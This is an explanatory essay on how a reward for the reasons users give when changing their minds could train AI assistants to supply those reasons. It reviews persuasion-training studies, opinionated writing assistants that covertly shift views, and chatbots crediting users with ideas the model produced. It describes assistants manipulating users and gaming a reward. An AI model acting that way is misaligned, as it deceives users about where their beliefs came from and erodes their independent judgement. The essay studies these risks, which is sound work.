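# AI assistants that supply the reasons users give for changing their minds

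## Rewarding users for the reasons behind a change of mind

People often talk through questions with AI assistants when they already hold a view, and sometimes the view shifts. A developer who wants an assistant that helps people think might train it with a *reason-based update reward*, which is given only when a user's view shifts and the user gives a good reason. An *update* is a change in what a user believes or how confident they are, and the *reported reason* is the reason the user gives for it. A weakness of this scheme is that the assistant can write the reason itself and leave the user to repeat it.

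Dana, a hypothetical user, thinks universities should drop standardized admission tests because the tests favour applicants from rich families. In one version of the conversation, the assistant asks what admissions officers would look at instead. Dana lists essays, recommendation letters and activities outside school. The assistant asks how a poor applicant would fare on those. After some thought, Dana remembers a cousin whose parents hired a consultant to shape his essay. "I'm less sure now," she writes. "Without the test they'd lean on essays and activities, and money buys those even more easily."

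In the other version, Dana opens with the same view and the assistant immediately replies that tests do favour the wealthy, but without the test, universities would rely on essays and activities, and money buys those even more easily. Dana writes back: "I'm less sure now. Without the test, they'd rely on essays and activities, and money buys those even more easily."

Her last message is the same, word for word, in both versions. (Whether the argument about admissions is correct makes no difference here, since both conversations contain it.)

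Written instructions, without extra training, can make an assistant ask questions rather than supply opinions. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used this method to have a language model ask exactly one open-ended Socratic question at a time, each building on what the participant had just said. The choice between the two styles probably matters for the user. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a study of chatbots for student writers, cites earlier experiments in which feedback framed as questions improved people's own judgement of flawed statements, while AI that supplied opinions could shift what people believed.

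### How a reward shapes the assistant

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities that depend on the conversation so far. Training adjusts those probabilities, and so changes the assistant's *policy*, which is the way it chooses its replies.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe one step of such training in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. Their program ran four conversations from the same starting scenario, with a second language model playing the other person (a *simulated user*). It scored each conversation, then made the replies in conversations that scored above the average of the four more likely and the replies in those that scored below it less likely. For example, if the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.4, so the replies in the first two conversations become more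 likely and those in the other two less likely. The program then repeated this with new scenarios.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to know why a conversation scored well. If the high-scoring conversations share a habit, that habit becomes more frequent, whether or not the designer intended it. The results therefore depend heavily on exactly what the designer scores.

The simplest thing to score is whether users say they have changed their minds. But users can make this kind of statement, a *verbal concession*, without changing their minds. People say "you're right" to be polite, or because they want the conversation to end. Simulated users also concede easily. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Clients Stop Following* that language models playing therapy clients often went from resistance to compliance within a few turns, which inflated the scores of the counselling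 models talking to them.

A stated reason looks like better evidence of a changed mind than a bare concession. Someone who concedes out of politeness has little need to explain why, and a user who gave way to flattery or pressure has no good argument to report. Two established practices already treat stated reasons as signs of change: ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge, and motivational interviewing, a counselling method. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) says that clients in motivational interviewing should discover their own motivation.

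Scoring the reasons behind a change of mind could also help with accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a scoring model to pick the reply it predicted would move a person's opinion most. On openly available language models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. If the reward depends only on how far an opinion moves, a false argument can score as well as a true one. A designer who scores the reasons can at least try to penalize false ones.

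So the idea is a sensible one, and each step towards it fixes a real defect in the step before.

### The reward, and what it leaves out

In its plainest form the reward is

R = u × q

where u is 1 if the user reports an update and 0 if they do not, and q is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reported reason. An *LLM judge*, a language model used to score or classify text, supplies q.

Because the two terms are multiplied, the assistant earns a substantial reward only when the user both reports an update and gives a good reason for it. A user who writes only "fine, you're right" has u = 1 but gives the judge no reason to credit, so q and R are both near 0. A user who writes "that's a clever argument, but I still disagree" may offer something worth scoring, but u = 0, so the assistant earns nothing. Dana reports an update and gives a decent reason, so if the judge scores that reason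 at 0.8, the assistant earns 0.8.

It earns 0.8 in both versions. To see why, write m for Dana's final message. Both u and q depend on m and on nothing else. Now let s be 1 if the assistant stated the reason, or led her to it, before she gave it, and 0 if it did not. Then

R(m, s = 1) = u(m) × q(m) = R(m, s = 0)

for every possible message. The origin of the reason has no place in the formula.

This holds for a single conversation with a given final message. Across many conversations, the assistant's style can still matter a great deal, because it changes which final messages users write. The average reward is the probability that a user reports an update, multiplied by the average quality of the reasons among those who do. If questions lead 30% of users to report an update, with an average q of 0.7, the average reward is 0.21. If polished arguments lead 40% to report one, with an average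 q of 0.8, it is 0.32, and training will move the policy towards polished arguments. These figures are invented, and real users might behave differently, but the direction is plausible because a language model can usually phrase a reason better than a person who has just thought of it. A judge that rewards clear phrasing will therefore give higher scores to reasons copied from the assistant.

A designer could show the judge the whole conversation and tell it to mark down anything the assistant said first, but that would be a different reward, one that includes s. It is easy to leave s out, and people who score conversations for other purposes have done so. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label what a smoker says for or against quitting. Under its instructions,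 a client who merely agrees with a therapist's argument against change counts as having made such an argument, so the label doesn't record who raised it first. The system does guard against pushy counsellors separately, by having the simulated client refuse or resist when the counsellor departs from the method.

### Supplied reasons and held reasons

In the second version, Dana may have been taught something rather than fooled. The reward does not record two separate facts about her reason. The first is whether it was a *supplied reason*, meaning that the assistant stated it or led her to it before she gave it. The second is whether it is a *held reason*, meaning that it supports her belief and she can apply it without the assistant, wherever it came from.

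| | Held | Not held |
|---|---|---|
| **Not supplied** | Dana works the point out and can use it later | Dana improvises a reason that has little to do with what she believes |
| **Supplied** | Dana learns the point from the assistant and can use it later | **Coached rationale:** Dana repeats the point as her own but cannot use it |

All four Danas can send the same final message, and all four then earn the assistant the same reward.

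The bottom-right cell is the failure, a *coached rationale*. This is a supplied reason that the user reports as their own but does not hold. If Dana repeats a supplied reason she does not hold, but writes "you've given me an argument I can't answer, though I'm not sure I follow it", it is not a coached rationale, because she has been candid about where the reason came from.

The cell to its left is ordinary learning. People learn most of what they know about admissions, or anything else, from teachers, books and friends, and nobody thinks less of a reason because it was learned that way. An assistant does its job when it explains a good argument to someone who then understands it. Any remedy that penalized every supplied reason would also penalize this kind of teaching.

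The two cells differ in what Dana can do next. Suppose a friend tells her about a university that plans to drop tests, essays and activities and instead draw names by lottery from everyone with passing grades. If she holds her reason, she will notice that it does not apply to this plan, because the lottery leaves nothing for money to buy. If she has only the sentence, she may well repeat it as an argument against the lottery too. Nothing in her original message indicates which she would do.

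The line between the rows is also blurry. Even in the first version, the assistant's second question, about how a poor applicant would fare, pointed Dana towards her answer, though she still had to find it and brought her own evidence to it. If the assistant had asked "Isn't it easier to buy a good essay than a good test score?", she would only have had to say "yes", and the reason would count as supplied by the assistant even though it was phrased as a question. AI tutors can give answers away through questions like this too.

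### Does anyone train on users' reported reasons?

In *MIThinker* (June 2026), Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with motivational interviewing, a counselling method meant to draw out a client's own motives. They trained a small language model to write down what a counsellor might be thinking before each reply; a larger model then writes the reply. The reward is the sum of three scores. The first is 1 if the thought follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The second checks six features of the thought (the chosen strategy, and the estimates of the client's belief, desire, intention, emotion and trust) against a reference thought that another language model reconstructed from a recorded counselling session. The third comes from a general model of what people judge to be good reasoning.

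All three scores apply to the counsellor's thoughts, not to anything the client says afterwards. Yang and colleagues also measure how often their counsellor evokes a motivation to change. With one underlying model, it did so in 49.5% of simulated sessions, compared with 30.5% when the same model had only a basic instruction. They use this figure only to evaluate the system, not to train it. MIThinker is therefore not an example of a reason-based update reward, and neither is the counselling system of Qin and colleagues, whose reward depends on the simulated client's emotional improvement and on orderly progress through the session.

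Persuasion research comes nearer. The system of Liu and colleagues has a close counterpart to u. When the simulated user reaches a decision, the persuader gets 3 points for acceptance, 1 for acceptance subject to some outside check, −1 if the matter stays open and −3 for rejection. The reward also includes a judge's score for the full transcript and the change over the conversation in the simulated user's answers to three hidden yes/no questions, one of which asks whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of test scenarios, against 35.8% for the best version trained without the hidden questions. But the system has no counterpart to q, so acceptance earns the same points whether the simulated user has an excellent reason for it or none. *ToMAP* (2025) likewise rewards a persuader for the rise in a simulated listener's agreement, but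 not for the listener's reasons.

Hackenburg and colleagues built the largest example with real people. They trained their scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. They measured belief by asking participants to rate their agreement before and after talking. They also collected written explanations of participants' initial opinions, which are close to reported reasons, but they used these to tailor the assistant's arguments and did not score them.

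One project trained a model on people's own acknowledgements of a changed view. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, a poster awards a "delta" to a comment that has shifted their thinking. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished abstract from a University of Zurich team, describes a version of the language model GPT-4o that the team fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas and then used to post on the forum. The model learned to imitate those comments and received no reward for the deltas its own comments won. Its comments won a delta 9% of the time, compared with 17% for models without the fine-tuning and 3% for human commenters. The experiment drew criticism because forum members had not given informed consent, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

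The same abstract includes an edited thread about teachers' pay that shows why q would matter. The poster awards one delta with thanks for raising "factors that I previously ignored", but doesn't name them. The poster awards another to a commenter who had proposed raising pay for all teachers, and restates the proposal in agreement. The two count equally as deltas, but under R = u × q the first would earn next to nothing and the second a good deal more, even though the poster's point in the second came from the commenter.

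An assistant can score what users say about their own thinking without being trained on it. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), an assistant for people facing a decision, counts the distinct thoughts a user expresses and estimates how deep the reasoning goes. During the conversation, it uses these scores to steer its next question towards whatever the user has explored least.

No published system appears to train an assistant on the quality of the reasons users report for changing their minds, though companies do not publish every reward they use, so a private one may exist. So far the failure is a prediction that nobody has reported observing in this exact form. Building such a system would take little new engineering. Liu and colleagues already reward a stated decision and run a judge over the transcript, and a developer could come close to R = u × q by asking that judge to grade the user's reason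 instead.

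## How assistants supply arguments: the evidence from writing and discussion

An assistant can get a reason into a user's message in at least five ways. The table shows how each might work with Dana's reason, that money buys essays and activities more easily than it buys test scores.

| Route | How it might go with Dana |
|---|---|
| Inline suggestion | Dana is drafting a post. She types "Without the test, universities would", and grey text after her cursor offers "rely on essays and activities, which money buys even more easily". She presses a key to accept it. |
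| Direct argument | The assistant states the point in its reply, and Dana repeats it. |
| Leading question | The assistant asks, "Isn't it easier to buy a good essay than a good test score?" Dana says yes. |
| Restatement | Dana writes that rich families get ahead whatever universities do. The assistant replies, "So what you mean is that dropping the test would help them even more." Dana says that's exactly what she means. |
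| Crediting the user | The assistant writes, "As you pointed out, essays are easier to buy than test scores." Dana pointed out nothing of the kind, but she lets it stand and later repeats it as her own point. |

Restating what someone has said can be harmless. Counsellors often do it to check that they have understood a client, and if the assistant had only told Dana that rich families seem to win under any system, it would have added nothing. Dana complained that the rich always get ahead, which is no reason to keep the test. The assistant supplied the reason by adding that dropping the test would make things worse.

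Of these routes, inline suggestions have the best controlled experiments. Direct argument has a large persuasion literature, including the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. Researchers have studied the other three routes much less.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports on conversations in which people and language models discussed a motion and could each shift the other's position. Among the 73 participants who reported a change of opinion, the models' most common tactic was a probing question, such as asking for the participant's thoughts on some aspect of the motion. These questions shifted people 45% of the time, and 31% of users rated them persuasive. The analysis leaves out everyone whose opinion didn't change, so the figures don't show how well questions work in general. The questions were also fairly open. One participant answered by describing the features they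 would want in an organization, and then moved towards supporting the motion. That person seems to have come up with the reasons themselves, as Dana did in the first version of her conversation. A leading question leaves the user much less to work out, and it can be harder to spot afterwards because the assistant never asserts anything.

The same participants rated replies that drew on their own stories as the most persuasive. This gives some reason to expect restatement to work, since an argument tied to something the user said may already feel partly like their own. But this is a guess based on a small, selected group.

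### Crediting users with the assistant's ideas

*Dead Cognitions* (Tuor and Claude, 2026), an essay Aaron Tuor wrote with Anthropic's language model Claude, calls the last route in the table "attribution laundering". The essay describes chatbots that do the substantive thinking in a conversation and then credit the user with the result. This differs from ordinary flattery because the chatbot tells users that they had the idea, as well as that the idea is good.

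The essay compares two replies to a muddled message. One tells the user that they may be conflating two issues and offers to separate them. The other tells the user that they are touching on an important tension and offers to draw out what they are getting at. Tuor and Claude expect people who rate replies to prefer the second almost every time. They argue that training will favour replies that overstate the user's contribution, because developers train chatbots on such ratings.

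This is plausible, but the essay contains no data. Nobody showed the two replies to raters or measured whether users who receive the second kind come to overestimate what they contributed. Tuor had also picked the conclusion before Claude produced arguments for it. The list of prompts at the end of the essay begins with Tuor asking Claude to imagine a short position piece with a title about language models becoming "Master Manipulators". According to the essay's colour coding, Claude originated or developed the ideas in 72% of the text.

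The colour coding produced one small real example. In an early draft, Claude credited Tuor with noticing a gap in the existing research, and Tuor objected that Claude had done the literature review. But Tuor also had to point out that the colour coding was his own idea, which Claude had failed to mark as his. Claude made mistakes in both directions, so the cause may have been confusion about who said what rather than flattery. Either cause would be a problem for a reason-based update reward, because a user who reads "as you pointed out" may believe it in both cases.

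### Suggestions that appear while people write

Much better evidence comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show in a large study that an assistant favouring one side can change both what people write and the opinions they report afterwards. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion.

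A control group of 507 people wrote without help. The others, split into two groups, had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Hidden instructions directed the model to explain why social media is good for society when it assisted one group, and why it is bad when it assisted the other. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended view.

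To measure the effect on the text, Jakesch and colleagues had 500 other people label each sentence by the side it took. Writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. Writers with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

Some of the effect looks like paid participants accepting whatever would finish the task. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. The effect was still clear in the slower group, and most people did a good deal of the writing. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole. In the remaining quarter or so, the writer usually began the sentence and the assistant finished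 it.

A few minutes after the writing task, everyone answered a survey. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which researchers usually call small effects. The effect on the posts was more than twice as large, at about 0.5 standard deviations. A reward based on what users write could therefore overstate how much their views have changed.

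Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased or that it influenced them. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 30% of those it argued against did. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. Participants also thought highly of the assistant, and only 15% of those it disagreed with said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

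The experiment carries over to Dana only in part. Because it was randomized, there is good evidence that the assistant caused the difference between the groups. But Jakesch and colleagues measured participants' attitudes without asking them to explain any change of mind, so we don't know how many would have given the assistant's arguments as their own reasons. They also told the assistant which side to take rather than training it for a reward, so the experiment is evidence of how users respond to such an assistant, but not of whether training would produce one.

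The setting differs too. A writer can adopt suggested words by pressing a key, whereas Dana has to compose her own reply in a chat. That extra step might protect her from the assistant's influence, but it might also strengthen it, because writing out an argument can itself change the writer's view.

### Reasons the writers would not have given

Jakesch and colleagues counted how often people argued for each side, but two people can argue for the same side with different reasons. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at where the ideas came from. They had 19 people write about social media with a similar opinionated assistant, then immediately replayed the session and asked them what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

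One participant already thought social media was harmful, which was also the view expressed in the assistant's suggestions. The assistant changed only the reason the participant gave for that opinion. Looking back, the participant said, "I probably would've given a different reason why its harmful." Another had planned to write mostly about the positives but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because the points "weren't wrong". A third said some suggestions made points they agreed with but hadn't thought of at the time.

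These accounts are the closest thing in this literature to a supplied reason, and the interviews also suggest how assistants come to supply one. People started by thinking about their own lives, such as friends they had made during the pandemic or a wife who had lost friends over political arguments. Then a suggestion appeared and they read it. Several complained that they had stopped thinking about what to write and were just reading. They usually asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion.

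A reason can easily seem true. Most of us agree with many statements about social media that we would never have thought of and that play no part in why we hold our views. If Dana accepts "money buys essays" because it seems true, she has learned that she agrees with it, but not yet whether it has anything to do with her doubts about dropping the test.

The writers still felt in control, since they could always delete or change a suggestion. One admitted drifting from an originally neutral position but was comfortable with this, reasoning that they could have taken anything back.

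The interviews involved only 19 people, and stopping the recording at each suggestion drew attention to the suggestions. To look for the same pattern in a larger sample, Bhat and colleagues went back to the data from 2023 and used language models to sort the text of 1,291 sessions into 20 topics, such as mental health. Writers were much more likely to cover a topic in their final essay if the assistant had suggested something on it. The link remained after accounting for text that writers had accepted directly, so people also seem to have written about suggested topics in their own words.

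Some of this link must come from the writer influencing the assistant. The assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so someone already writing about mental health would tend to get suggestions about mental health. But a few participants said in interviews that they hadn't planned to write about a topic, which suggests that the assistant influenced writers too.

### Warnings, and people who accepted nothing

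The 2023 experiment covered only one topic and did not measure people's opinions before they started writing. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both gaps in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two further experiments on a total of 2,582 people. They registered their plans in advance, which left less room to pick out favourable results afterwards.

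In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education, a topic close to Dana's. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third had no writing assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before starting.

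In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic.

The suggestions often included reasons, so accepting one could give a participant both an opinion and a justification for it. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

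In both experiments, attitudes moved towards the assistant's side. Dolan puts the shift in the first experiment at nearly half a point compared with the control group, on a five-point scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. Science News also reports almost half a point, without separating the two experiments. A shift of that size would result if half the group moved one step and the rest did not move. In the second experiment, people moved from their own earlier answers towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not. This is better evidence that people changed their minds than a difference between groups, because it compares each person's answers before and after.

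About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and according to Dolan, their attitudes shifted too. They weren't randomly assigned to this subgroup, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the randomized groups. But the resulting bias would probably understate the shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none were presumably less favourable to its position to begin with. If they still ended up closer to it than the control group did, reading the suggestions probably had some effect.

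A user can adopt an assistant's argument without copying any of its words, so a check that looks only for repeated phrases would miss such cases.

The writing assistant shifted people's views more than reading a list of arguments did, so information alone can't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the influence comes from people working the assistant's views into their own text. That explanation fits less well with the people who accepted no suggestions, unless they put the suggested ideas into their own words. The conditions also differed in other ways. The list came before the writing and was the same for everyone, while the suggestions appeared when a writer was looking for something to say and continued that writer's own sentence.

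A direct argument in a chat falls somewhere in between. It arrives as a separate message, like the list, but it responds to what the user has said. Under a reason-based update reward, the assistant gets no reward until the user writes out the reason.

As in 2023, most people did not notice the bias or its effect on them. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others straight after it, but neither approach reduced the shift.

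Warnings do seem to work in some conversations. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the view most economists hold while staying truthful. ChatGPT was less persuasive with participants who had first read that its training data leaned towards sources from the political party they opposed.

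These experiments differ in two ways, and either could explain the results. One warning linked the model to a political opponent, while the other said only that the tool was biased. Also, people in a debate can see which arguments come from the other side and discount them, whereas people using a writing assistant see a half-finished sentence of their own. If the second explanation is right, users would be better protected against direct argument than against restatement or crediting, where the assistant presents its argument as something the user said. Nobody appears to have tested this.

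The measurements also came soon after the writing, so the shifts might not have lasted. Jakesch, Bhat and Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell, helped write all three of these studies of opinionated writing assistants, and the result would be more secure if an unconnected group replicated it.

### Endorsing reasons from a model that had only a number

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, a different group, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), used assistants that were not instructed to favour a side. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A language model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) wrote its own version, which the participant edited until it reflected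 their opinion. The participant then chose which paragraph would better explain their opinion to someone else.

Participants edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the model's to avoid effort. Of those who favoured the model's version, 52% explained that it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

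For each participant, the model received the full paragraph on one proposal, the list of reasons on another, and only the numerical rating on the third. When it had only a rating, such as 72, it had to come up with the reasons itself. Even then, participants edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs and preferred the model's version more than half the time.

Some of the model's reasons will have matched the participants' own by coincidence, because there are only so many common arguments about a well-known political issue. Röttger and colleagues measured how the paragraphs came across to readers, so we can't tell from their results how many of the reasons were new to the writer. Participants who preferred the model's paragraph also weren't reporting that they had changed their minds. They had little at stake, and people writing to an employer or a newspaper might edit more carefully. Still,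 participants had just listed their own reasons, and many then chose to represent their opinion with a paragraph from a model that had not been given that list.

They did this even though the paragraphs changed how they came across. More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know who had written what, rated the versions that writers had been willing to accept. On 100-point scales, the model's help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. When Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how acceptable various changes would be, most didn't want a model to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up, the researchers showed 669 new writers notices about such effects before they edited and again before they made their final choice. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the model's paragraph or preferred it.

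The readers' ratings are also relevant to q, the quality score in the reward. Readers rated paragraphs written with the model's help 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer than the writers' own. An LLM judge that rated text as these readers did would favour reasons copied from the assistant.

The help also made writers look more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the tenth percentile of apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the ninetieth gained only 2.6. If the same thing happens to the quality of reported reasons, a high q will be less informative about the user, because people will submit polished reasons whether their own are weak or strong.

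Röttger and colleagues reduced one of these effects, the increase in apparent extremity, by about 55%. They had the model write several paragraphs and used a scoring system to pick the one predicted to come closest to the writer's own stance. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the model's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident. A developer who judges an assistant by whether users are happy to sign its text therefore has an incentive not to fix the problem.

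### A bot that adds arguments to a discussion

Assistants sometimes have good reason to supply arguments. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) set out to do this because online discussions often cover only a few of the considerations that matter.

Researchers asked 66 experts about the use of AI in healthcare and turned the answers into a list of arguments for and against it. They then put people into chatrooms in groups of four or five to discuss the subject for ten minutes. In some groups, a program called ArgumentBot compared the discussion with the list after two, five and eight minutes and randomly picked an argument nobody had raised. It posted the argument as a question that began "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation. Participants did not have to respond, and the bot was not designed to promote either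 side.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,786 and then 2,611 participants. To count the distinct arguments people made, they removed the bot's messages and had a language model match the remaining comments to the list. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with the model on 80% of them, so the counts are somewhat rough. In the first experiment, groups produced an average of 14.7 distinct arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and 17.4 when it appeared as a moderator. When it appeared as an ordinary participant in that experiment, it had no significant effect on the number of arguments each person gave. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no clear difference.

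Those increases are between one and two arguments per group, and the bot contributed three arguments to each discussion. So participants could have produced the entire increase by repeating some of the bot's arguments, but they could also have thought of new points in response. Vuk and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their count can't separate them, a limitation it shares with R = u × q.

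For researchers who want to improve group discussion, it hardly matters if the bot supplied every new argument, because the discussion is better when the group considers more of the relevant ones. It would matter a great deal to someone who used the number of arguments to measure how well people think for themselves.

The bot's contributions were also easier to see than an inline suggestion because each arrived as a separate message under the name Alex. In every version of the experiment, people who had the bot reported meeting more arguments that were new to them, so they noticed, at least in a general way, that they were getting outside input. In the second experiment, participants in most of the groups with the bot felt that the discussion represented people's views less well, perhaps because the bot's points didn't always fit what they were talking about.

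Vuk and colleagues reproduce an exchange that shows how hard it can be to say who an argument belongs to. A participant called Baldwin had suggested using AI to analyse charts of patients' vital signs. The bot then asked whether the group had considered rare symptoms, which AI can spot in healthcare data when humans might miss them. Baldwin answered "exactly", added that AI would have much larger databases to draw on, and said that it could replace a nurse in detecting problems. The bot raised the point about rare symptoms, but Baldwin had already been arguing along those lines, and he added the point about databases himself. If he had said afterwards that the discussion had made him keener on AI in hospitals because it catches what nurses miss, the bot would have supplied part of that reason, and he might well have held it too.

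## Why people give a supplied reason as their own

If the researchers had asked Baldwin straight after the discussion whether the point about rare symptoms was his, he would probably have answered in good faith but could still have been wrong. People make honest mistakes about why they changed their minds, what they chose a minute ago and who first had an idea. Any of these mistakes can lead a user to report a supplied reason as their own.

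### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off on choosing the first things they see. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered.

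Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people say why they did something, they are usually judging what would plausibly lead someone to do it, rather than remembering how they decided. For example, they think of a stocking's fine weave because that seems like a reason to prefer it, while its place on the table doesn't. To them, this judgment can feel just like looking inward.

An older experiment they review is closer to Dana's situation, because somebody else planted the idea. In 1931, the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people couldn't find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. After several minutes, Maier would walk past and casually set a cord swinging, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

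Maier then asked the participants how they had thought of the solution. A typical answer was "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found helped nobody. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the effective one had played any part.

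The moving cord worked like a leading question. It left people one small step to take, and those who took it felt that the whole idea was theirs. But unlike a stated argument, the hint was wordless and looked accidental. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the real cause correctly when it is conspicuous and seems plausible. An argument that an assistant states in full, on the subject under discussion, is both. So on their account, Dana should be fairly good at recognizing that a direct argument changed her mind. She should do worse with a leading question, a restatement of her own words, or a suggestion that finishes her sentence.

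Even users who remember what the assistant said may not recognize its influence. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

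Nisbett and Bellows tested the general explanation. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had superb grades and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. A second group guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings, without seeing the application.

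The readers and the people who had only guessed gave almost the same answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The readers' answers about the applicant's intelligence also closely matched the details' real effects, with a correlation of 0.94. Their answers about how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed did not, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. The people who had only guessed were as accurate as the readers on all four traits.

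If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a user who has no idea why they changed their mind will look for a plausible reason, and the assistant has often supplied one. An LLM judge will rate a plausible reason highly, so the quality score, q, can be high even when the user doesn't know why they changed their mind.

### When people report accurately

Smith and Miller argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They also reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own thinking. They thought researchers should ask when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

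Nisbett and Wilson had conceded some weaknesses themselves. They had picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong in them, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The position of the stockings may have been only one of several causes of the choice, and some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish.

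Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they were attending to, and do it best while still attending to it. Errors appear when a researcher asks about something the person never attended to, because the person has no memory of it and has to infer an answer. Long delays and general questions about how someone usually thinks also make reports less accurate.

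By these standards, the question used for a reason-based update reward comes at a fairly good moment, because the user has only just changed their mind and has probably been paying attention to the arguments. But "why?" is one of the questions Ericsson and Simon worry about, since people may have no direct record of their reasons to consult.

They also discuss what would make such a report more convincing. Someone could say, without remembering anything, that they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. But if they immediately name particular goals that suit the problem and fit the other evidence about how they solved it, it is hard to see where those details came from except memory. Dana's cousin with the hired consultant is a detail of this kind. He is better evidence of her thinking than the sentence about money buying essays, but she left him out of her final message, so a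 judge that reads only that message would not know about him.

A philosophical objection affects what we can conclude about coached rationales from these experiments. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing why she preferred the right-hand pair.

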